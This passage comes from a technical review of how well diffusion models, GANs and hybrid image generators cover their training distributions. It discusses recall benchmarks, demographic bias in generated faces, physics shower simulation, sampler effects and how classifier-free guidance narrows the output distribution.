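| ADM | Diffusion | None | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| ADM | Diffusion | Classifier | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| LDM-4 | Diffusion | None | 10.56 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| LDM-4 | Diffusion | Scale 1.5 | 3.60 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
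| DiT | Diffusion | None | 9.62 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| DiT | Diffusion | Scale 1.25 | 3.22 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| DiT | Diffusion | Scale 1.5 | 2.27 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| SiT | Diffusion | Yes | 2.06 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

The SiT figures come from *Back to Basics* (2025). The recall values often quoted for diffusion models, 0.57 for DiT and 0.59 for SiT, were both obtained with guidance. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists both models with 250 × 2 network runs per image, where the factor of two is the extra prediction without the label. StyleGAN-XL also used a classifier to steer its generator during training.

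Without guidance, DiT's recall is more than twice that of BigGAN-deep, but a third of its images are not close to any real image. A fairer comparison uses models with similar precision, and there the diffusion models still have higher recall. At a precision of 0.87, guided LDM-4 has a recall of 0.48 and BigGAN-deep has 0.28. Lightly guided DiT has a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.62, while StyleGAN-XL has a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.53.

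Recall for the same model can differ between papers by as much as the smaller advantage. *StudioGAN* (2022), a benchmark of GANs, gives BigGAN-deep the same FID of 6.95 as the table above but a recall of 0.38 instead of 0.28. It gives StyleGAN-XL a recall of 0.61 instead of 0.53, which would put that GAN ahead of guided DiT. The original paper, *StyleGAN-XL* (2022), places the model's recall between BigGAN's and ADM's. The table therefore clearly supports ranking diffusion models above BigGAN-deep, but only weakly supports ranking them above StyleGAN-XL.

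Recall also varies with model size among diffusion models. In *Back to Basics*, the recall of JiT, a diffusion transformer that works directly on pixels, rises from 0.50 for the smallest version to 0.62 for the two largest. The smallest version has lower recall than StyleGAN-XL. RAE, a recent diffusion model, has a recall of 0.67 and an FID of 1.13. Unguided DiT had the same recall, but an FID of 9.62.

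The table by Deng and colleagues also includes generators that produce an image in a single pass and are trained without a discriminator. Their recall is between 0.56 and 0.62, so good coverage does not require many sampling steps.

As with the ImageNet GANs discussed earlier, labels set each class's share of the samples, so the differences in recall mainly reflect how varied the samples are within each class.

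### Matching generated images to real ones

Recall is also insensitive to proportions, even within a class. *CADMA* gives a finer picture by applying its one-to-one matching of real and generated images to published models. Its ImageNet comparison covers six diffusion entries, three GANs and two models that generate images as sequences of discrete codes. For each, it uses 25,000 generated images (25 per class) and the same number of real ones. The generated images come from the collection that Stein and colleagues released, so once again the models were not trained under matched conditions.

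The matched share and the surplus below are published figures, and the other two columns are calculated from the published scores by subtraction. "Missed" is the share of real images with no generated image nearby, and "outside" is the share of generated images with no real image nearby.

| Model | Matched share | Surplus | Missed | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.461 | 0.113 | 0.359 | 0.426 |
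| StyleGAN-XL | 0.571 | 0.057 | 0.209 | 0.372 |
| GigaGAN | 0.549 | 0.044 | 0.207 | 0.407 |
| ADM, no guidance | 0.492 | 0.027 | 0.200 | 0.481 |
| ADM, guided | 0.674 | 0.034 | 0.162 | 0.292 |
| DiT, scale 1.5 | 0.786 | 0.042 | 0.127 | 0.172 |
| DiT, scale 4 | 0.826 | 0.145 | 0.139 | 0.029 |

*CADMA* reports an average matched share of 0.708 for diffusion models and 0.527 for GANs. Most of that difference depends on which diffusion models the average includes. Unguided ADM has a lower matched share than StyleGAN-XL or GigaGAN, and it misses about as many real images as they do. Almost half of ADM's images lie outside the regions that the real images occupy, so they cannot match anything. Poor image quality therefore lowers the matched share, as poor coverage does, and guided models benefit because their images look more real.

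The surplus column measures oversampling more directly. Unguided ADM has the lowest surplus in the table, and BigGAN has about four times as much. But DiT with a guidance scale of 4, also a diffusion model, has the highest surplus, so its samples are more crowded together than those of any of the GANs.

The LSUN bedroom photographs need no labels, so the class quota does not affect the comparison. *CADMA* uses 50,000 images per model for this data set. Three ordinary diffusion models have surpluses between 0.015 and 0.031, compared with 0.111 for StyleGAN and 0.240 for Projected GAN. Matched shares are less one-sided, with StyleGAN at 0.465 and DDPM at 0.439. On the FFHQ portraits, the only diffusion model, LDM, has the highest matched share, 0.606. StyleNAT, a GAN built from transformers, follows with 0.561 and has a slightly smaller surplus, 0.054 against 0.067. Across the data sets, diffusion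 models with little or no guidance generally oversample less than GANs, but the best GANs come close.

### Group shares in generated faces

In *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, Perera and Patel (2023) found that a diffusion model overproduced the majority group in its training data, the opposite of what the theory of denoising training suggests. They trained the model on 28,760 photographs of people labelled Black or White from FairFace, a collection of faces with race and gender labels. Of these photographs, 57% showed White faces, while a classifier labelled 66% of the generated faces White. They generated as many faces as there were training photographs, so sampling error is only about half a percentage point, too small to explain the shift.

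They then compared the two families on subsets of 300, 700, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 photographs, balanced separately for gender, race and age so that every group was equally common. On each subset they trained a diffusion model (a lighter version of ADM) and a GAN (StyleGAN2-ADA), and they applied the same classifiers to the output of both.

The GANs kept the balance between Black and White faces at every training set size. They kept the balance between men and women on sets larger than 1,000, but not on sets of 300 and 700. They roughly matched the proportions of the seven age groups, but produced too few people aged 11 to 20 or over 60. The diffusion models produced too many White faces throughout, especially when trained on 5,000 and 10,000 photographs. Their gender errors had no consistent direction. On FFHQ, they produced too many women with 300 and 10,000 photographs and too many men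 with 1,000.

The main reason for caution is the diffusion models' poor image quality. On the race-balanced set of 10,000 photographs, their FID was 97 for White faces and 89 for Black faces, compared with 18 and 17 for the GAN. Models with FIDs this high have learned the distribution poorly overall. Perera and Patel trained every model on a single graphics card at 256 × 256 pixels, with at least a million steps for the diffusion models, and this setup seems to have suited the GAN much better. The diffusion models had a better FID only on the smallest sets, where Perera and Patel suspect that they were copying training photographs. Copying does not guarantee the right shares either, because the models reproduced some photographs more often than others.

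The labels are another weakness. The race classifier was 97% accurate on real photographs, but its accuracy on distorted generated faces is unknown, and if its errors mostly went one way, they could look like bias in the generator. The published age results also conflict. For the diffusion model trained on all of FFHQ, the text gives age shares identical to those of the training set, but the discussion reports a fall in the share of people over 50.

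The result was the opposite when image quality was closer. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) compares diffusion models and GANs trained on CelebA and on DeepFashion, a set of clothing photographs. The models used no labels or guidance, and classifiers measured how often each attribute appeared in the samples. Both families shifted these frequencies from those in the training data, but BigGAN shifted them more than the diffusion models did, even though its FID was similar.

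The two studies are compatible if an undertrained diffusion model gets group shares wrong. Noisy faces from different groups still overlap at fairly low noise, so the shares depend on how accurately the network denoises at those levels, and a poor network can make large errors there. Perera and Patel's results are still good evidence that diffusion training does not preserve group shares by itself, but weak evidence that GANs preserve them better when both kinds of model are well trained.

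### Particle showers

In particle physics, researchers can draw new examples from the true distribution whenever they need them. A particle that hits a calorimeter, the part of a detector that measures energy, sets off a shower of further particles. The program Geant4 simulates these showers accurately but slowly, and physicists train generative models to imitate it. Because Geant4 defines the target distribution, any difference between a model and Geant4 is the model's error.

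*CaloChallenge 2022* (2024) reports a competition in which every team had the same Geant4 training showers and the same tests, but chose its own network, its size and the amount of tuning. One test trains a classifier to identify which entry generated a given shower, then applies it to new Geant4 showers. Each entry's score is the average log probability that the classifier assigns to that entry on the new showers.

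This score is closely related to forward KL. With an ideal classifier and equally many showers from each entry, the probability for entry i is

$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{q_i(x)}{\sum_j q_j(x)}$$

where q_i is the density of that entry's showers. The denominator is the same for every entry, so the difference between two scores is the difference between the entries' forward KL divergences from Geant4. An entry that never produces some kind of real shower would lose heavily, and the method does not need any model to report its density. On photon showers, the entries based on diffusion models and normalizing flows, another family that trains on likelihood, consistently scored better than those based on GANs and VAEs.

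On the same showers, some entries had precision, recall, density and coverage close to those of Geant4 itself. Most of the GAN and VAE entries matched Geant4 on precision and coverage but had much lower recall and much higher density, which measures how tightly generated samples pack around the real ones. Their showers were realistic but concentrated in the most typical part of the distribution.

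An earlier paper, *Score-based Generative Models for Calorimeter Shower Simulation* (2022), compares several versions of a diffusion model with a GAN trained with the WGAN-GP loss, all built by the same team. On the competition's second data set, the width of the showers from every diffusion version was within 10% of Geant4's in all layers of the detector. On the third, which divides the detector more finely, the GAN's showers were consistently too narrow. One diffusion version, which adds noise without shrinking the original signal, also produced showers with shifted energy and width. Another was as accurate as on the second data set, so whether the diffusion model matched Geant4 depended on the choice of noise process.

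Physicists have largely moved towards diffusion since then. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a study using data from the ATLAS detector at CERN, describes diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models as the state of the art for simulating showers. These models take longer per shower than the fastest GANs but are far faster than Geant4.

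## Which part of diffusion training prevents mode dropping

Diffusion models differ from GANs in their loss, in the noise added to the data, and in generating a sample over many steps instead of one. Comparing a trained diffusion model with a trained GAN can't show which difference prevents mode dropping, because all of them change at once. Some hybrid models change only one or two of them.

### A GAN that generates in several steps

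Xiao and colleagues kept the adversarial loss and split generation into at most eight denoising steps. At each step, the generator of their denoising diffusion GAN takes a noisy image x_t and a random vector z and outputs an estimate of the clean image. The sampler then draws a less noisy image x_{t−1} from a Gaussian that depends on x_t and this estimate. The discriminator takes both noisy images and estimates whether x_{t−1} is a plausible denoised version of x_t. Its real pairs come from adding noise to training images.

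The generator uses the non-saturating loss, so with an ideal discriminator each step minimises the softened reverse KL, which penalises missing modes only lightly. On CIFAR-10, the researchers varied the number of steps and kept the network design the same:

| Version | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.19 | 14.6 |
| 2 steps | 0.54 | 4.08 |
| 4 steps | 0.57 | 3.75 |
| 8 steps | 0.56 | 4.36 |
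| 4 steps, without z | 0.42 | 20.6 |

With one step, x_t is almost pure noise and the model is an ordinary GAN. Adding a second step brought most of the gain, and the four-step model matched the recall of DDPM, which takes 1,000 steps. On StackedMNIST, the four-step model produced all 1,000 digit combinations with a KL divergence of 0.071, compared with 0.42 for StyleGAN2. A model can therefore cover the modes without a forward KL loss. In early experiments, Xiao and colleagues replaced the GAN at each step with a variational autoencoder trained on forward KL, and this version consistently generated poor samples.

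They also tested the noise by itself by training a one-step GAN with the same network and using the diffusion noise only as data augmentation for the discriminator. Its FID was 13.2, barely better than the 14.6 without noise and far from the 3.75 of the four-step model, though FID measures coverage only indirectly.

The ablation probably overstates how much extra steps would help a good GAN. Its one-step version has a recall of 0.19, while StyleGAN2 reaches 0.41 on the same data, so a network designed for diffusion seems to make a poor one-step generator. Adding steps also changes the generator's training inputs. A multi-step generator receives noisy versions x_t of real images, including images from rare modes, while a one-step generator does not. If the noise is light, x_t still shows which mode it came from, and the discriminator can reject an output from another mode.

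### Why a large step needs several possible outcomes

The correct distribution for one denoising step follows from Bayes' rule:

$$q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) \propto q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})\,q(x_{t-1})$$

The first factor is the Gaussian noise that the forward process added, and the second is the density of the noisy data. If the step is small, the first factor is so narrow that the second hardly curves over that width, and the product is nearly Gaussian. A larger step widens the first factor until it spans several modes, and the product can then have several peaks. An ordinary diffusion model represents each step with a single Gaussian, so it needs many small steps.

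If 80% of the data are at +1 and 20% are at −1, a model that removes all the noise in one step should turn pure noise into +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. The best single Gaussian has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so most of its samples fall where there are no data. A generator with a random input z can instead send 80% of its z values to +1 and the rest to −1.

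When Xiao and colleagues removed z from the four-step model, FID rose from 3.75 to 20.6. Recall fell to 0.42, still more than twice that of the one-step GAN. Part of the gap between the two models' recall may come from the metric, since recall can rise when poor samples are spread widely.

Splitting generation into steps can also protect a mode when the generator favours the more likely outcome. Suppose the model first produces noisy values at σ = 1, where the two modes merge into a single peak with no gap to cross. It then removes the remaining noise by moving each value to the mode more likely to have produced it. Values below −0.69 go to the secondary mode. They make up 16% of the noisy values, so the secondary mode gets 16% of the samples instead of 20%. A one-step generator that always chose the more likely mode would never produce the secondary one.

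Xiao and colleagues similarly attribute the better coverage to each step being easy to model, because x_t already determines so much of the result. They add that noise smooths the data, which makes the discriminator less likely to overfit. The augmentation experiment suggests that smoothing matters less than conditioning on x_t.

### Scores with a generator, and a discriminator without one

*Unifying GANs and Score-Based Diffusion as Generative Particle Models* (Franceschi, Gartrell and colleagues, 2023) separates the generator from the signal that trains it. It treats samples as particles that move in the direction that increases some function h, which comes from the discriminator in a GAN and from scores in a diffusion model. Without a generator, each particle follows the slope of h at its own position. With one, the samples share parameters, so each sample's movement blends the directions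 of many, as in Durr and colleagues' model of GAN training. Either signal can be used with or without a generator, which gives two new models, one that moves particles using a discriminator without a generator and one that trains a generator using scores.

A Score GAN has a one-pass generator but no discriminator. A diffusion network, trained beforehand, supplies the score of the noisy data, and a second network keeps learning the score of the generator's own noisy samples. Each update adds noise to a generated image and moves the image along the first score minus the second. (Some methods for distilling diffusion models use the same difference.)

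A Discriminator Flow has no generator. Sampling starts from noise and moves each image along the gradient of a discriminator that also receives the current time. Training is slow because it has to simulate this path to obtain generated images at each time. The table gives the FID of all four combinations. EDM is a standard diffusion model.

| Model | Signal | Generator | MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
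| EDM | Scores | No | 3 | 10 |
| Score GAN | Scores | Yes | 15 | 35 |
| GAN | Discriminator | Yes | 3 | 19 |
| Discriminator Flow | Discriminator | No | 4 | 41 |

Adding a generator to the score-based model and removing the generator from the GAN both made the models worse. Franceschi and colleagues attribute the two new models' weak results to a lack of experience in tuning them.

On MNIST, one version of the Score GAN collapsed severely, while neither model without a generator collapsed. Franceschi and colleagues concluded that the generator is the main cause of mode collapse. This is consistent with the fact that a continuous generator must be steep to reach separate modes, and their interpolations also support it. As the input noise changed gradually, the two models with generators produced smooth transitions between images, while the two without often switched abruptly from one digit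 to another. A sampler that can separate neighbouring inputs this sharply has less trouble with gaps between modes.

The collapse itself is weaker evidence. Franceschi and colleagues deliberately induced it by giving the data score twice the weight of the generated score, and they showed it only in sample images, without counting modes. This weighting also changes the target, so at a given noise level the generated samples stop moving when the model's density is proportional to the square of the data's density. For two equally shaped modes with weights 0.8 and 0.2, squaring gives weights of about 0.94 and 0.06 and makes each mode narrower.

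EDM uses the same two-to-one weighting without harm because its noise level falls during sampling and the extra pull moves the samples to the next, less noisy distribution. A Score GAN draws its noise levels at random, so nothing offsets the extra pull. The example shows that a one-pass generator can collapse without adversarial training, but not whether the generator or the unbalanced weights caused the collapse.

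### Drifting Models

If a one-pass generator were the main obstacle, other one-pass models should have trouble covering the data as well. Deng and colleagues trained one, called a Drifting Model, without a discriminator or a diffusion model. For each generated sample x, the program computes a drift:

$$V(x) = \sum_{y\,\in\,\text{real}} w(x,y)\,(y-x)\;-\sum_{y\,\in\,\text{generated}} w(x,y)\,(y-x)$$

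The weights w fall with distance in proportion to exp(−‖x − y‖/τ), where τ sets the range, and add up to one within each sum. Real examples attract the sample and other generated samples repel it. A squared-error loss then trains the generator to output x + V(x) instead of x. When the model matches the data, the two sums cancel on average and the drift is zero.

With Gaussian weights, the drift is proportional to the score of the noisy data minus the score of the noisy samples. This difference is the signal of a Score GAN with equal weights, at a single noise level and evaluated on clean samples. Deng and colleagues proved that this drift is zero everywhere only if the two distributions are the same. For the weights they use in practice, they proved this only when both distributions are Gaussian.

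In a two-dimensional test with two modes, Deng and colleagues started the generator with all its samples in one mode, and the samples still spread to both. The missing mode attracts the samples, but only if the attraction has a wide enough range. In the example with data at +1 and −1, if the generator produces only +1, the drift towards the missing mode is 0.065 with Gaussian weights of width 1 and 0.0002 with width 0.5. On images, they combined three ranges, which gave slightly better FID than any single range.

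Attraction and repulsion must be balanced. Doubling the attraction, a change much like the one that made the Score GAN collapse, raised FID on ImageNet from 8.46 to 86.16. Doubling the repulsion raised it to 112.84. The generator was the same in every case, so these results strengthen the suspicion that the weights on attraction and repulsion caused much of the Score GAN's collapse.

The final models have a recall of 0.62 on ImageNet when they generate compressed images, and 0.56 to 0.58 when they generate pixels. With compressed images, their precision is about 0.8, so they compare well with guided DiT, which has a recall of 0.57 and a precision of 0.83, and StyleGAN-XL, which has a recall of 0.53 and a precision of 0.78. Unguided DiT has a higher recall of 0.67, but its precision is only 0.67.

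Deng and colleagues couldn't get the method to work on ImageNet without a pretrained image encoder, which supplies the features for measuring distance. The method also needs many real examples in each batch. Raising the number per class from 1 to 64 improved FID from 20.43 to 8.46. Even with 64, a mode that makes up 1% of a class would be absent from about half of the batches.

### Adversarial flow models

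Drifting Models replace the discriminator, but Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, kept it. They train a transformer generator with the paired loss and approximate R₁ and R₂ penalties, and add one term:

$$L_{\text{ot}} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_z\left[\|G(z)-z\|^2\right]$$

The noise z has the same number of entries, n, as the image, and the term penalises the distance between them. In an ordinary GAN, infinitely many mappings from noise to images can match the data, and the generator may keep switching between them during training. The added term favours the mapping that moves the noise the least. Its weight shrinks during training, because a large weight would pull the generator towards copying its input.

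Without this term, training diverged at every strength of the slope penalties, with FIDs above 170 after 20 passes through the data. With it, the best setting reached an FID of about 54 after the same number of passes. The largest one-pass model eventually reached an FID of 2.38 with guidance and 3.98 without. Recall scores include 0.53 and 0.54 for the unguided models, all but one of which use a single pass, and 0.56 and 0.59 for the guided models. These are far above BigGAN-deep's 0.28 but below unguided DiT's 0.67. Lin, Yang and colleagues suggest that this kind of difference comes from the losses, because forward KL favours coverage but produces more unrealistic samples, while an adversarial loss is less sensitive to outliers.

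They also separated the number of steps from the amount of computation by building one-pass generators that run the same transformer blocks two or four times in a row, without producing an intermediate image. These had FIDs of 2.08 and 1.94, slightly better than the 2.11 and 2.02 of models with the same parameters that took two and four steps. The benefit that Xiao and colleagues found from extra steps may therefore come partly from a deeper network. These results are only FIDs, though, so they don't show whether depth improves coverage as much.

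Adversarial models don't always benefit from more steps either, although small steps suit a Gaussian denoiser. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) notes that training becomes increasingly unstable as the interval between noise levels shrinks, and that the objective breaks down when the interval is zero.

### Is one pass the obstacle?

A model can generate samples in a single pass without having low recall, and the recent results don't depend on one particular training signal. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) trains a one-pass generator by moving its samples to reduce a transport-based distance from the data, and reaches an FID of 1.29 on ImageNet. This kind of distance is affected by missing modes, but the FID doesn't show how well the model covers them.

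Diffusion models, denoising diffusion GANs and Drifting Models all use real examples directly in the generator's training, as targets, noisy inputs or points of attraction. This seems to explain their coverage better than the number of steps does. Using real examples this way isn't strictly necessary, since R3GAN's generator learns only through the discriminator and still produces all 1,000 combinations on StackedMNIST. No experiment here varies only this factor.

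The recall scores on ImageNet also leave the steepness argument largely untested. The generator receives a class label, and since labels are discrete, it can jump from one class to another without being steep in its noise input. Drifting Models also receive randomly chosen vectors from a small learned set, which may allow similar jumps within a class. Deng and colleagues' image experiments all use labelled ImageNet. They show that one pass can produce varied images within each class, but they don't test whether it would give unlabelled, well-separated modes their correct shares.

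## Where diffusion models still lose or distort modes

Denoising training uses every example, but a model's output also depends on the network, the sampler, the guidance scale and any later distillation. Each of these can reduce variety or change how often each mode appears.

### Faults in the learned network

The training loss is an average, so it can look normal even when the model badly undersamples a mode. In *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models*, Ding, Quan and Tu (2026) fitted diffusion models to eight equal Gaussians in a ring. Two models had similar average losses, although one had collapsed severely. The collapsed model stood out in the variance of a second quantity, which is close to ln(p/q) for a well-trained model. Here p is the data's density and q is the model's. The loss tracks the mean of ln(p/q) over real examples, which is the forward KL.

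Suppose the data has eight equally likely modes. One model gives a single mode a hundredth of its proper share and divides the remaining probability evenly among the other seven. Another produces four of the modes 1.78 times as often as it should and the other four 0.22 times as often. Both have a forward KL of 0.46 nats, but the variance of ln(p/q) is 2.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second.

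A network's design can also prevent it from representing the full spread of a mode. In *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion*, Cui, Pehlevan and Lu (2025) analysed a two-layer network simple enough for equations to predict its samples. The network estimates the clean example from a noisy one, x, by adding a learned nonlinear term to b·x, where b is the strength of a skip connection that passes the input straight to the output. In one example, the data were a Gaussian with the same covariance as the 7s in MNIST. During training, the samples spread first along one main direction of variation and then along a second, but their variance remained far too small.

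The skip connection caused this. In the directions that the nonlinear term doesn't cover, only b controls the spread of the samples. If the noisy input is t times the example plus (1 − t) times the noise, and training uses only t = ½, as in the MNIST example, b tends to

$$b = \frac{2\Lambda}{1+\Lambda}$$

where Λ is the data's average variance per direction. By the time a deterministic sampler reaches t, the samples have a variance of (1 − t)^(2(1−b)) in those directions. With Λ = 0.1, b is 0.18, and at t = 0.98 the variance is 0.0017, about sixty times too small. Real images have a few directions with large variance and many with very little, so their Λ is usually small.

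The right value of b for Gaussian data depends on the noise level and rises to 1 as the noise disappears, but this network uses a single b for every level. The problem therefore comes from the network's design rather than the denoising loss, and a skip connection that varied with the noise level could avoid it. Cui and colleagues suggest fixing b at a larger value instead of training it. When they trained a second model on the first one's samples, its variance was even smaller and its samples had lost all meaningful structure.

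### Network depth and the majority's share

Deeper networks can also change how often a model samples each mode. For *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues trained diffusion models without labels on CelebA, where 41.68% of the photographs show men. The networks differed in the number of encoding blocks, the stages that compress an image into a more abstract representation. Each model generated 10,000 images, so the sampling error in the share of men is about half a percentage point.

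| Encoding blocks | Share of men | Average perceptual distance between images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.33% | 22.91 |
| 2, enlarged | 40.85% | 23.26 |
| 3 | 39.18% | 23.17 |
| 4 | 37.22% | 25.65 |
| 5 | 30.36% | 28.03 |
| 6 | 28.85% | 29.12 |

The enlarged two-block network tests whether parameter count explains the shift. In a parallel experiment on MNIST 6s and 9s, a two-block network with about as many parameters as the six-block one roughly kept the data's proportions, while deeper networks overproduced the more common digit. Depth therefore seems to matter more than parameter count. The last column of the table rises as the shares get worse, so a model can generate more varied images overall while underrepresenting a group.

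Hakemi and colleagues explain the effect by comparing a diffusion model to a nearest-neighbour classifier. They argue that a more abstract representation merges neighbouring modes, and that the merged mode mostly produces examples of the majority kind. If each output followed a majority vote among nearby training examples, 60% of which belonged to one group, that group would make up 65% of outputs with three neighbours and 73% with nine, but a balanced data set would stay balanced. The analogy fits the pattern, but it doesn't explain why the denoising loss fails to correct the error, since the loss does penalise wrong mode proportions at intermediate noise.

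Larger networks sometimes cover more of the data. Dombrowski and colleagues applied their image-matching test to six sizes of EDM-2, a diffusion model trained on labelled ImageNet. The estimated share of the training set's diversity that the model captured rose from 46% for the smallest to 77% for the second largest, and was 75% for the largest. Recall rose only from 0.65 to 0.71. Because labels fix the share of each class, these figures mostly measure variety within classes. A large network may capture that variety better even if it gets unlabelled groups wrong.

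### Clustering caused by deterministic samplers

A diffusion sampler can add fresh noise at every step or follow a deterministic equation, which usually needs fewer steps. Both methods give the same distribution if the scores are exact and the steps are small enough, but they can differ when the scores are learned. In *On the Collapse Errors Induced by the Deterministic Sampler for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 20,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Some deterministic samples were unusually similar to one another, such as faces with the same gender, direction and background colour. The same networks produced less similar samples when the sampler added fresh noise.

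Zhang and colleagues call this crowding of samples a collapse error. It can occur within a single mode, so a model may produce every mode in the right proportion and still concentrate its samples in small parts of each. To measure it, they count each image's neighbours within a fixed distance and compare how often very high counts occur in the generated and training sets. Unlike Arora and Zhang's duplicate test, this measure uses the training data as a baseline.

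The cause lies at the start of sampling, when the image is almost pure noise. Predicting the noise should be easy there, because the right answer is almost the input itself. But on a mixture of two Gaussians, wider networks made worse predictions at high noise. The error stayed small when the same networks were trained only on high noise. Learning the difficult low-noise task had made the networks worse at the easy one, which the researchers call a see-saw effect. On CIFAR-10, larger models also had a lower loss at low noise and a higher one at high noise.

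The effect of these errors depends on the sampler. The errors are similar from one step to the next, so a deterministic sampler keeps pushing an image in the same wrong direction. Over 100 steps, identical errors add up to 100 times a single error, while independent ones typically add up to about ten times. A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise that moves the image around, so the errors vary more between steps. Paths that start apart can also converge where the errors point towards each other, which produces the clusters.

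Three remedies each reduced the clustering on the Gaussian mixture, which supports this explanation. One adds a short random correction after each deterministic step, another uses separate networks for high and low noise, and the third adds a skip connection whose strength varies with the noise level. Switching from one deterministic solver to another made little difference. The clustering therefore comes mostly from errors in the learned scores, which deterministic sampling exposes.

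### Sampler settings and the majority's share

Fresh noise doesn't correct every distortion. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva et al., 2025) kept trained models fixed and changed only the sampler. In most but not all images in its data sets, a label is linked to a second attribute, such as a digit to its background colour. The paper measured the share of generated images that followed this link.

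On coloured MNIST digits, the attribute's share was lower than in the data when sampling used few steps and higher when it used many. Adding more fresh noise raised it further. Noise injected at levels above 40 or below 5 had almost no effect, so the share depended on noise added at intermediate levels, as the earlier calculations for two modes would predict.

When Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, was given the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of women in its images fell from 5.1% to 1.3% as the number of steps increased. A score that predicts human preference stopped improving much earlier, so tracking image quality would not have revealed that the share of women was still falling.

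Roos and colleagues suggest that fresh noise makes samples jump between paths, and that jumps towards the majority are more likely than jumps away from it. This can't be the whole explanation, because unequal jump probabilities can leave the shares unchanged. If 90% of samples are in the majority, and the noise moves 10% of the minority samples to the majority and 1.1% of the majority samples back, about 1% of all samples move each way. An exact denoiser preserves this balance, so the shift must come from errors in the learned scores or from the size of the steps. The results also differ on whether noise is necessary. The number of steps affected the coloured digits only when the sampler added noise, but it affected Stable Diffusion with a deterministic sampler.

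Roos and colleagues propose defining a model's learned distribution as the one its sampler approaches with very many steps. By that definition, the amplification belongs to the network, and the milder bias at few steps is a numerical artifact. It is still unclear how much of Stable Diffusion's bias is amplification, because the true share of men for such a short prompt is hard to establish. Roos and colleagues cite work by Seshadri and others, which found that the difference between detailed training captions and short test prompts explains much of the apparent amplification.

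### Samples between modes

Diffusion models can also generate examples that lie between two modes, where there are no data. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) called this mode interpolation and, according to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, linked it to networks that underfit the score at low noise. For data at +1 and −1, the best denoiser's output switches from one value to the other with a slope of 1/σ², which is 100 at σ = 0.1. A network that can't represent such a steep change makes the switch more gradually, so it outputs a blend of the two modes for inputs in between.

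Generating samples in the empty gap between modes is the opposite error to dropping a mode. Model A, which drops the secondary mode, has an infinite forward KL but a finite reverse KL. A model that puts 5% of its samples in the gap and divides the rest correctly has an infinite reverse KL but a forward KL of only 0.051 nats. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.95. Because the denoising loss bounds forward KL, it prevents missing modes much better than it prevents samples in the gap.

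Large sampling steps produce samples that blend modes, even with an exact denoiser. If a sampler for the 0.8/0.2 mixture removes all remaining noise in one step from σ = 0.5, about 8% of its samples land between −0.9 and 0.9. If it lowers the noise to σ = 0.2 before that final step, only about one in a million do.

*DPM-OT* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) attributes blended images to networks that approximate a continuous process when real data have abrupt boundaries between classes. It replaces the early denoising steps with a discontinuous map, which divides the space of pure noise into regions of equal probability, one for each training image, and sends all the noise in a region to a noisy copy of that image. An ordinary diffusion model then removes the remaining noise. On CelebA, recall was 0.78, compared with 0.42 and 0.46 for the fast samplers DDIM and DPM-Solver. Precision was slightly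 higher, at 0.79 compared with 0.75 and 0.71.

The gain in recall is not very surprising, because every sample starts from a stored training image chosen uniformly at random. If few denoising steps remain, the result may also stay close to that image. A better starting point can restore coverage, but this method gets one by reusing the training set at sampling time.

### How guidance changes the distribution

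Guidance deliberately changes the distribution. For a label or prompt c, the sampler replaces the network's noise prediction with

$$\epsilon_w(x,c) = \epsilon(x) + w\left(\epsilon(x,c)-\epsilon(x)\right)$$

where ε(x) is the prediction without c, ε(x, c) is the prediction with it, and w is the guidance scale.

Predicted noise is proportional to the negative of the score, so the guided score is the gradient of log p(x) + w log p(c|x), where p(c|x) is the probability that an ideal classifier would give to label c for image x. At w = 1, this is the ordinary score for the label. A larger w favours images that are easier to recognise as c.

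Suppose half of a photo collection has the label "dog" and half the label "wolf". Of the dog photos, 80% show dogs indoors and 20% show huskies in snow. Of the wolf photos, 60% fall in the same snowy mode as the huskies, and the rest are elsewhere. A snowy photo is then a dog photo with probability 0.25, and an indoor one with probability 1. If the sampler followed the guided density exactly, the indoor mode would be 4^w times as common as the snowy one:

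| Guidance scale | Indoor dogs | Dogs in snow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 89% | 11% |
| 2 | 94% | 6% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Guidance has made each dog easier to recognise, but the minority has almost disappeared. Guidance can also narrow a mode. If images with the label have a variance of 1 and images in general have a variance of 2 around the same centre, a guidance scale of 4 reduces the variance to 0.4. Real samplers only approximate the guided density, because combining the conditional and unconditional scores at each noise level doesn't give the scores of the guided density with noise added.

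The falls in recall reported earlier for guided DiT and LDM-4 are consistent with this. In the table by Dombrowski and colleagues, DiT and LDM at 256 × 256 pixels have recalls of only 0.34 and 0.21, with precisions of 0.94 and 0.96. Such high precision suggests strong guidance. Their estimated diversity is 23% and 16% of the training set's. Roos and colleagues similarly found that the proportion of images following the majority pattern rose with the guidance scale, from below the proportion in the data to above it.

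Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, measured coverage by drawing many images for each prompt. An automatic checker judges whether each image satisfies the prompt, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k images passes. If a single image passes with probability q, pass@k for that prompt is 1 − (1 − q)^k. A model that always succeeds on half of the prompts and never on the others has an average pass@k of 0.5 for every k. A model that succeeds 30% of the time on every prompt has an average pass@k of 0.3 with one image, 0.51 with two, and 0.97 with ten. For benchmarks that grade images on a scale, the equivalent is the average best score among k images.

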